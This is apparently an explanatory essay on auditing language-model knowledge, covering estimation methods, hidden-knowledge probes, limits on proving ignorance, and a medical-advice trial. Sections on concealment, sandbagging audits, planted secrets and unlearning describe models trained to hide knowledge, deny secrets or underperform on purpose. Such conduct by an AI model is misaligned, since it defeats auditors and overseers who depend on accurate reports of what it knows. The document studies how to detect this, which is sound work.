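The overlap may be small because each list is a small sample from a huge store of knowledge. If the three deep learning lists were random samples from the same store, the number of matches would imply a store of about 109,000 statements, with each list containing between 2% and 4% of it. The lists weren't random samples, and they should have overlapped much more than random ones would, because the prompt was for "fundamental knowledge points" and models tend to give the best-known facts first.

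Each model also divided the subject into its own topics, so the models did not all answer the same questions. This would reduce the overlap, but probably not to almost nothing, since three outlines of deep learning are likely to share some topics.

The Qwen comparison suggests that missed duplicates are the main cause. The two versions' lists hardly overlapped on any of the three subjects. On deep learning, the shares were 57.7% and 42.2%, which leaves no room for a single match. Even two random lists of 3,000 statements from a store of 100,000 would share about 90.

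If so, every model's recall is too low. Yang and colleagues could test this by running one model twice and passing both lists through the same filter. If two runs of the same model also overlap by only a few per cent, the small overlap between different models is no evidence that they know different things.

### One audit for each version

The two Qwen versions also differed in the share of their statements that passed the relevance audit, and the difference depended on how long the questioning went on.

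| Subject | Version | Pass rate after the first turn | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | General | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| | Coding | 96.4% | 86.4% |
| Machine learning systems | General | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| | Coding | 97.0% | 88.4% |
| Probabilistic methods | General | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| | Coding | 72.3% | 60.1% |

On the two subjects closest to programming, the coding version started ahead, but the general version had overtaken it by the tenth turn. Which version an auditor preferred on those subjects would have depended on how many questions they asked per topic. On probabilistic methods, the coding version was behind from the start.

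Yang and colleagues predicted this pattern before the experiment. They relied on earlier research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, improves the model's first attempt but makes its further attempts less varied. Their prediction makes the result more convincing, though they tested only one pair of models.

The paper describes the coding version's poor results on probabilistic methods as "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that the new training overwrote older knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because different questions might still draw out that knowledge. But the comparison shows that an audit's result applies only to the version of the model tested, even on subjects where later training should have improved the model's knowledge.

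### Estimating what has not come up

Statisticians can estimate what a sample has missed by counting the items that appear only once, a method they first used for animal species. Suppose an auditor asks a model for a beekeeping fact 1,000 times, in separate conversations with the same prompt, and 200 facts come up exactly once. The chance that the next answer will be a new fact is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

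The reason is that each of the 1,000 answers, had it come last, would have been new only if no other answer contained the same fact. This is true of 200 answers. The next answer should behave much like the first 1,000, so it has about a 20% chance of being new. This rule is the simplest form of the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

The same reasoning works for the Babylon crawls. Of the 53,320 different statements, 32,461 appeared in only one run. These make up about 28% of the 116,708 statements the ten runs produced, counting repeats, so about 28% of an eleventh run's statements would probably be new. Some of these would be old facts in new words, because the counts depend on exact wording. An auditor who reported this percentage alongside the list would give readers a much better idea of its completeness than one who reported only that the crawl had finished.

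The rule estimates how fast new items are arriving, not how many are left. A 20% chance that the next fact is new could mean that a few hundred fairly common facts are missing, or a million very rare ones. The rule also requires separate draws from the same procedure, so it does not work for a long conversation in which the model sees its earlier answers and avoids repeating them.

### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, go further and estimate the total. (They are a different group from the one that built WMDP.) Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

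1. Ask the model the same open question many times.
2. Remove answers that an outside source does not confirm.
3. Group different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use these counts to estimate how many more items would appear with further questioning.

They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, aiming for variety and including rare ones. They looked up each name in Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sources, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page.

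The last step assumes that each theorem turns up at random at its own steady rate. Let *t* be the amount of further questioning, as a multiple of the original amount, and let λ be the number of times a particular theorem would appear on average in a sample the size of the first. The chance that it is absent from the first sample and then appears in the further questioning is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−*t*λ)).

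Nobody knows λ for a theorem that has not appeared. But expanding the second bracket as a series in λ produces terms that match the expected counts from step 4. If *n*₁ is the number of theorems seen once, *n*₂ the number seen twice, and so on, the expected number of new theorems is

*tn*₁ − *t*²*n*₂ + *t*³*n*₃ − …

This works well when *t* is 1 or less. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, and then the formula multiplies *n*₂ by 10,000 and *n*₃ by a million, so that a tiny error in either count would swamp the result. They therefore use a smoothed version that stops after *k* terms and shrinks the multipliers:

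new items = *h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ, where *h*ₛ = −(−*t*)ˢ × P(*B* ≥ *s*).

Here *B* is the number of successes in *k* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/(*t* + 1). They chose *k* = 8 for most models. With *k* = 8 and *t* = 100, each theorem seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts about 26, and each seen three times adds about 52.

The table gives the results for seven of the nine models. It counts only items with "theorem" in their name.

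| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, and that including the unexpressed part can change which model ranks higher. For instance, GPT-3.5 named more theorems than its successor GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. Li and colleagues see this result as support for the method, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on more text.

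The estimates were checked by using half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the remaining answers would contain. The predictions were close, which supports the method for up to three times the original amount of questioning. The published totals are extrapolated to 100 times the original amount, which the check does not cover.

Some of those totals can't be right, because they are lower for a whole class than for part of it. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total for a class that includes laws, lemmas and formulas as well as theorems is 203, which is lower than its total for theorems alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash's estimates are 478 for the broader class and 515 for theorems. Mistral-7B's are 1,276 for diseases of all kinds and 1,723 for diseases that affect particular parts of the body.

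Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 partly because the estimates hardly changed once *t* passed about 80. But with *k* fixed, the formula levels off as *t* grows, whatever the model. When *k* is 8, for example, the multiplier for theorems seen once can't exceed 8, and the other multipliers have limits too. The levelling off is therefore not evidence that the estimate has reached the model's total.

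The most suspicious result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded 201 distinct theorems, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters yielded 1,331. Part of the gap may come from unequal sampling. Claude's most frequent theorems appear about 5,000 times each, which suggests that it produced about 5,000 lists instead of 30,000. But DeepSeek-V3 produced all 30,000 lists and still yielded only 241 theorems. It gave almost the same answer every time despite the instruction to vary it, with the Pythagorean theorem in 29,999 lists and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in 29,982.

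KnowSum therefore seems to measure how varied a model's answers are under one prompt. Li and colleagues explicitly use the same formula to measure diversity in another experiment, which asked the models to describe a dream job. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also came first in that experiment, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last. When the task was to write search queries that would find relevant medical papers, the small Llama was by far the worst of the nine models. This makes it even harder to believe that it knows over six times as many theorems as Claude, although the search task didn't test mathematics.

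An auditor could settle the matter by asking both models to state each of 100 theorems that Llama named and Claude did not. This would also test more than the ability to name theorems, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is different from understanding them. Their check of names was not strict, since Mistral-7B's most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem".

For an audit, the simple Good–Turing rate is more useful than KnowSum's total, as long as the auditor states which prompt it applies to. A low rate for DeepSeek-V3 would mean that repeating this prompt would produce few new answers. The auditor should then change the prompt, for example by asking separately about theorems in geometry, number theory and probability.

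### Knowledge that sampling misses

Repeated questioning misses facts that the model practically never outputs. Gekhman and colleagues found such facts with a different measure of knowledge. For each question, they used a signal from the model to score a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

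One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, so the question is harder than it looks. The correct answers are "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answers are "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

The first signal is the probability that the model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, would produce each answer. The model gives "BMW" 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. "Volvo" still ranks above the other three wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" ranks below all four. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so the score is 0.375. The second signal comes from showing the model each answer and measuring how strongly it leans towards calling the answer true. Here the correct answer ranks higher in five of the eight pairs, for a score of 0.625. The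 third signal comes from the classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, for a score of 1.

The first two signals are external, because they use only the probabilities of the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal signal scores clearly higher on average than the best external one. They compared the signals on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and a judge model marked them right or wrong. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it.

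The internal score was higher than the external score for all three models on all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. This difference is relative, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was good at recognising correct answers when the researchers showed them to it. An auditor who presents possible answers and asks whether each is true may therefore find knowledge that open questions miss.

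For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. These include the 9% of questions for which the classifier ranked first an answer that the model had never produced. The figure was 7.2% when the count included only questions for which the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The models' ordinary answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 answers the classifier scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it further, to 32.0%. Most of the possible improvement was therefore lost because the model had not generated the correct answer.

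Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and some people would hesitate to call recognition knowledge. The study also used only one wording per question, although the definition calls for an average over several. Another wording might have produced some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. Still, the result shows that sampling one prompt many times can miss facts that the model can distinguish from plausible errors.

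To look for such facts, an auditor needs a source of candidate answers. Existing databases can supply them, but they hold far more facts than anyone would want to test. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to narrow the search by predicting, from a fact's text alone, whether a model would judge it correctly. For GPT-4o, the best predictions were right about 89% of the time on facts from one database but only about 60% on another. An auditor could use such predictions to choose which facts to test first, but they would not reveal any fact missing from the database.

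## Can an audit show that a model does not know something?

A developer may want to claim that a model lacks some knowledge, such as a private person's medical history or the details of dangerous laboratory work. An audit can make such a claim more believable but can't prove it, because the model may hold a fact that the audit failed to bring out. An auditor who can only ask questions often can't tell whether the model lacks a fact or the audit missed it.

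### Five reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a developer claims that its model holds no medical facts about private individuals. A local newspaper once mentioned that a woman called Anna has diabetes, but the audit's results do not include this fact. The table gives five possible reasons.

| Reason | What happened | Test that would tell it from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model never learned the fact, or lost it in later training | None; the auditor has to rule out the other four reasons |
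| Question never asked | The program never reached Anna's name | Search the log of questions for her name, and ask about her if it isn't there |
| Failure to recall | The model holds the fact but did not produce it in reply to that wording | Reword or reverse the question, offer several illnesses to choose from, allow thinking, or have the model continue the newspaper article |
| Refusal | The model openly declines to discuss private people's health | Ask the same question about invented people, then repeat it on a version without refusal training |
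| Concealment | The model replies as if it had never heard of Anna | Retrain a copy briefly on facts about other people, then ask about Anna again |

Models often fail to recall facts they have encoded, especially about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encoded rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. A missing answer about an obscure person like Anna is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a missing answer about a film star. Letting models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not state directly. Giving them a choice of answers removed their disadvantage on reversed questions.

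A model that is allowed to think may also work out a fact that its weights don't contain. This makes no difference to Anna, because a user would learn about her diabetes either way, but the developer may find no source text to remove.

Auditors should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model declines to discuss the health of both Anna and invented people, its refusal depends on the topic and doesn't show whether it knows anything about Anna. If it declines to discuss Anna but says it has never heard of the invented people, it probably has information about her. A single refusal is inconclusive either way, since the model may answer a different user.

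### No correct answers in 300 questions

Suppose an auditor has a list of 10,000 questions on a subject and draws 300 at random, and the model answers none of them correctly. If the model could answer a share *p* of the list, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than about 1% of the questions on the list.

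For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. A limit of 1% still allows about 100 answerable questions on a list of 10,000. Asking 3,000 questions would lower this to about 10. If a single correct answer could do serious harm, the auditor should ask every question on the list.

The calculation needs questions that a model can't get right by guessing, which rules out multiple choice. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% and can do better by spotting patterns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gave the right answer to 46% of the biology questions in WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even on these, a model that knew 3% of the answers and guessed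 the rest would score about 27%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The 1% limit also depends on three assumptions, each of which can easily fail: the draw was random, the model answered as well as it could, and the wording did not prevent it from answering.

Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a subject, so the auditor can draw at random only from a list that someone wrote. The limit then applies only to that list, and availability bias still affects which facts it leaves out. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the auditor wrote ten questions from each of 30 documents, a model that missed one of those documents in training would probably fail all ten of its questions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ measures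 how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 questions count as about 55, and the limit rises from 1% to more than 5%. If every answer is wrong, the auditor can't estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value.

Whether the model is really trying to answer matters even more, because a model that withholds everything it knows will also give no correct answers in 300 questions. Asking 3,000 questions would lower the limit but leave it just as misleading. Open refusals are easier to handle because the auditor can see them. If the model refused 60 of the 300 questions, the auditor should calculate the limit from the other 240, which gives 1.25%, and should not apply it to the kinds of question the model refused.

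Wording affects recall, which is the share *r* of the model's facts that the procedure brings out. This changes the limit on what the model holds, which is 1% divided by *r*. If *r* is 70%, the limit is about 1.4%. The auditor can't learn *r* from a test that found nothing, so they have to measure it in a separate test on facts that the model is known to hold.

### Detecting concealment

*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether a program could detect that a model was hiding knowledge without being given the topic. The researchers made versions of three models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, that each hid knowledge of one of five harmless topics: athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. They avoided topics such as weapons because safety training might already affect how models respond to them. A small language model, used as the detector, then classified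 short stories on unrelated themes as written by either a concealing model or an unaltered one.

The detector was right more than 95% of the time when the researchers had trained the models to withhold the topic, even when it had learned only from other models hiding other topics. When the researchers had only instructed the models to withhold the topic, its accuracy was at most 73%, compared with 50% for guessing, even after it had learned from stories by the same model. For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the detector did no better than chance and gave every story the same label. Using a larger detector didn't help.

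Ten computer science students tried a similar task on one of the small models. They were right 70% of the time for trained concealment and 64% for instructed concealment, but they often disagreed about individual stories.

The 95% figure may not apply to the largest models, because Ashok and colleagues tested trained concealment only in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The detector may also have responded to damage from the training, since these models wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories. If so, it might also flag a model that had really lost the knowledge through similar training.

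The failure on large models is less worrying for an audit that asks about the hidden topic. The instructed models were supposed to refuse or change the subject when asked about athletes, so a broad survey would probably have revealed a strange gap in what they said about sport. But if a model hid a narrow subject by pretending not to know about it, the gap would look like ignorance.

Ashok and colleagues respond by calling for developers to give auditors the model's weights. If a model was instructed to conceal what it knows, the auditor would only need to see and control its entire input, because then nobody else could add an instruction. Concealment that came from training would remain even after the auditor removed every instruction.

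*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to detect that a model is underperforming, even with access to its weights. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on certain tests than they could. A second team had to identify those two. After up to 160 hours without retraining the models, it classified only one of the five correctly, and the only model it was confident about deploying was one of the two underperforming models. It then had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

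Retraining was nevertheless the most promising method. In the full analysis, training on a single correct example from a test restored the withheld performance on that test in both underperforming models, but examples from other tests did not work. The same training also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

This ambiguity matters less in an audit of facts. Suppose the auditor retrains a copy of the model on a few correct answers about one group of people, then asks it about a different group that includes Anna. The retraining can't have taught the copy that Anna has diabetes. If the copy now reliably states this, the original must have contained the fact, and the developer's claim is false whether concealment or poor recall kept the original from stating it.

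If retraining doesn't bring out the knowledge, it is more likely that the model lacks it, but this still isn't certain. Taylor and colleagues warn that models built to underperform in an experiment may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Their experiment included only four such models, counting a practice round, and tested skills such as programming as well as factual knowledge. The rules also limited how much worse the honest models could become, because the researchers could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability.

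### Looking for planted secrets

Two other experiments planted something in a model and tested which auditing tools helped an auditor find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secret was a word the model hinted at, a coded instruction it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor.

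The best tools were black-box. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. When the auditor asked directly, these methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Results improved when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, so an audit only in English could have missed it.

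The white-box tools read the model's predictions partway through its calculations, or broke its internal activity down into features that people can label. They helped the auditor in most settings, but less than the best black-box tools did. Failing to find a secret with these tools does not show that the model lacks it, because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, and its internal activity may then contain no trace of it.

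*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
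| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus one simple black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation plus a black-box tool for which another model wrote many different prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points.

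Both studies found that the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. But Cywiński and colleagues got good results from simple black-box tools and fairly consistent help from white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not. This difference may be partly due to how much the auditor knew. In the first study, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender test it only had to choose between two answers. The investigator in *AuditBench* had to work out what was odd about each model. It often used its tools badly, and it ignored one tool in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Checking a claim that a model lacks specific knowledge is more like the first task, while looking for unexpected knowledge is more like the second.

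The method of planting also affected the results. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although every group had the same 14 behaviours. Cywiński and colleagues report that, in an earlier draft, white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word because the training had focused too narrowly on it. They corrected this by adding unrelated conversations to the training data. A tool's success on one kind of planted secret is therefore a poor guide to how well it would find knowledge a model picked up in ordinary training.

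### Planted knowledge as a control

In laboratory work, a positive control is a sample known to contain the substance a test should detect. If the test fails to detect the substance in that sample, a negative result on another sample is not evidence that the substance is absent. Planted knowledge can serve the same purpose in an audit. For example, a developer could train a copy of its model on texts containing 50 invented facts about fictional beekeepers and confirm that the copy had learned them. The auditor would then apply the same procedure to this copy as to the real model, without knowing which facts were planted.

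If the audit finds 40 of the 50, the estimate of *r* is 80%, and the 1% limit from the 300 questions becomes 1.25%. With only 50 planted facts, the true value of *r* could be as low as about 67%, so a cautious auditor would use a limit of 1.5%. If the audit finds none of the 50, it can't support any limit, and its failure to find something in the real model is no evidence that the model doesn't know it.

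In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used this kind of control. They trained models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and mixed these with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

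The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. An auditor would get a more precise estimate by planting more items than by repeating the audit on the same ones. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds to look for. An audit of a language model could pass its control just as easily if its designer knew what the developer had planted.

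An auditor that reports everything will find every planted item. In the stroke study, 60% of Astra's program-checkable reports failed the check, although most of these described real irregularities that were too small to pass. An audit of factual knowledge therefore needs negative controls too, such as BeQu's invented entities. If the model also makes confident statements about invented entities, some of its "correct" answers about the planted beekeepers may be lucky guesses.

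Planted facts can show only whether the audit can find similar knowledge. A fact repeated in hundreds of training texts is easier to find than one that appeared only twice, so the developer should plant some facts often and others rarely, and report the results separately. Harmless planted facts also can't test whether the model is honest about a sensitive subject, because a model that conceals what it knows about viruses could still tell the auditor everything it learned about invented beekeepers.

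### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject by filtering the relevant texts out of its training data. They can also try to remove the knowledge from a finished model by further training, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches on biology related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered text. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. They also applied circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing unwanted knowledge in a finished model, to unfiltered models and compared these with the filtered ones.

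An auditor who only asked questions could not have told which models had never learned the material, because which kind scored lower depended on the question format. The suppressed models scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored slightly lower when they had to assess each answer separately.

The difference appeared when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous material did not change, but the suppressed models quickly regained the knowledge. The suppressed models couldn't have learned it from those articles, so they must have retained it all along.

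The researchers also retrained the models on the hazardous material, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as earlier methods had. This test is harder to interpret, because a model that improves could be learning the material for the first time. But slow improvement suggests that the model had little stored knowledge to recover.

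Filtering the training data provides better evidence of absence than unlearning does, because it explains why the model would be ignorant, and retraining can test that explanation. Unlearning gives the auditor only a model that has stopped answering. Ashok and colleagues adapted unlearning methods to train models to conceal knowledge, and those models still held the answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow unlearning could accidentally leave a model that does badly on tests but keeps the dangerous ability. Traces of unlearning in a model's output show only that someone tried to remove the knowledge.

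The evidence for filtering has limits. The unfiltered model answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model. The researchers also drew their list of terms from documents published with WMDP, then tested the result on WMDP's questions. The good scores are therefore weak evidence about dangerous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attempts to bring out the knowledge set only a lower bound on what the model knows, because a better method might succeed.

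A model that lacks knowledge may still be able to use it if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions about the hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood being retrained and then questioned with the passage provided. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training text. The experiment could not rule this out because its models were so small.

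### The access an auditor needs

The access an auditor needs depends on which reasons for a missing answer they have to rule out. Ordinary black-box access is enough to check whether the program sent the model a question, and to try other wordings. Some of the best black-box tools need more access. For example, some have the model write the user's next message, which commercial services don't normally allow. To rule out hidden instructions, the auditor has to see the whole input. To rule out refusals, the developer should provide a version without refusal training and switch off any separate filters.

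The strongest reason to let auditors retrain a model is that it may have been trained to hide what it knows. They can retrain a copy on the developer's own computers, so the weights don't have to leave. A developer that relies on filtering should also let the auditor search the training text and see what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering hazardous material, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

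These tests take time, which is scarce just before a release. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the team never retrained one of the five models because it ran out of time, and it did not retrain another on the only test where that model was underperforming. The later analysis suggests that the team would probably have judged both models correctly if it had done so. A developer that plans to claim its model does not know a subject should therefore begin these tests on an earlier version of the model.

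## Will the model tell users what it told the auditor?

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 5% of the time. If an auditor asks the question 100 times in separate conversations, the probability of seeing the correct answer at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The auditor will almost certainly record the fact as something the model can state, even though a user who asks once has only a 5% chance of getting it.

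| Chance of the correct answer per attempt | Chance that an auditor sees it in 100 attempts | Users who get it if a million ask once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 100 |

If the model reveals a fact to 5% of users, the audit will find it even though 19 users in 20 won't receive it. If the rate is 0.01%, the audit will almost certainly miss the fact, but about 100 out of a million users will receive it.

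### "Can say" and "will say"

Ibuprofen can raise the blood level of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, to a dangerous point. The claim that a model can warn about this is true if at least one question brings out the warning, so one recorded reply proves it, and a hundred later failures don't disprove it. The claim that the model will warn users is about frequency. To make it, an auditor needs to specify which conversations count and in what share of them the model gives the warning. An auditor with only one recorded reply knows almost nothing about that share.

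The answer rate in use is a weighted average. For each way of asking, the auditor multiplies the share of users who ask that way by the share of replies that contain the fact. The sum of these products is the answer rate. The table shows the calculation with invented figures for users who take lithium and have a headache.

| What the user asks | Share of users | Replies with the warning | Contribution to the rate |
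|---|---|---|---|
| Whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| What to take for a headache, mentioning lithium | 30% | 50% | 15.0% |
| What to take for a headache, without mentioning lithium | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |

An extraction program that asked about lithium would record the warning, but only about 26% of users in total would see it. More medical knowledge would do little for the largest group, because their question doesn't mention that they take lithium. To warn them, the assistant would have to ask what else they take.

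The same average can also describe very different situations. A rate of 5% could mean that every user has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the answer each time they ask, or that one user in twenty always gets it because of how they ask and the rest never do. Repeating the question helps only in the first case.

A 5% rate is too low for a drug warning but could be far too high for dangerous information, because a persistent user can try again. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them have a 64% chance of producing the information at least once. The user would still have to recognise the right answer, which is easy if the other replies are refusals and hard if they are plausible mistakes.

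### The Oxford trial

The best measurement of this gap comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

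Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave these scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

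The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each of the three groups with a model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which would put its success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all answers on this question were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the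 case was.

These models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, so an audit would have found the medical knowledge the scenarios called for. People using the models named a relevant condition about a third of the time, and would have done better without the models.

### Where the information went missing

Information was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

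The first loss came partly from what people left out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

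The models' wrong suggestions help explain the second loss, in which participants saw a relevant condition but failed to report it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. An auditor who searches a transcript for the right condition will find it, but a user sees it beside one or two wrong ones, with little to help them choose.

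Part of the second loss may come from how the trial measured success. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness, and some may have written down one condition where a frightened patient would have remembered three. This can't explain the whole result, because the control group had the same task and pay.

The trial has other limits. The researchers planned the comparison between groups in advance but added the tests of the models alone afterwards. The scenarios described common conditions, which people may know how to look up, so a model could be more useful for rare ones. All three models are about two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people who use them would benefit. That is reasonable, because the models in the trial already scored close to the maximum at naming conditions.

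High exam scores didn't rule out poor results either. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the success rate among participants was below 20%.

### Wording and language

Two participants described the same emergency, bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues attribute this to small differences in wording. It could also be chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random and the same message sent twice might have produced both replies. An auditor has to test many wordings if wording is the cause, and repeat each one if it is chance.

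Some effects of wording are systematic, such as the difficulty models have with reversed questions. Someone who wants to know which band first played at the Boardwalk can't ask the easier question, where Oasis first played, without already knowing the answer.

Language is likely to matter more than phrasing. The Babylon crawls produced very different lists in different languages, so an audit in English is weak evidence about what a Turkish speaker will get from the same model. The Oxford trial recruited only English speakers, so it can't show how results differ in other languages.

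### Open questions and pointed ones

An open question doesn't specify which facts to include, and the model's answer will omit most of them. No model's answers in BeQu, the benchmark of 10,000 Wikipedia subjects, included more than 35% of the reference facts. A specific question can bring out a particular fact, but users have to know enough to ask it, and those who most need the lithium warning have never heard that painkillers could be a problem.

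Pointed questions can also lead the model away from the answer. Several participants in the Oxford trial mainly asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. A reply about stress can be accurate but omit the emergency. In two of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the model wrote at length about a single term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case.

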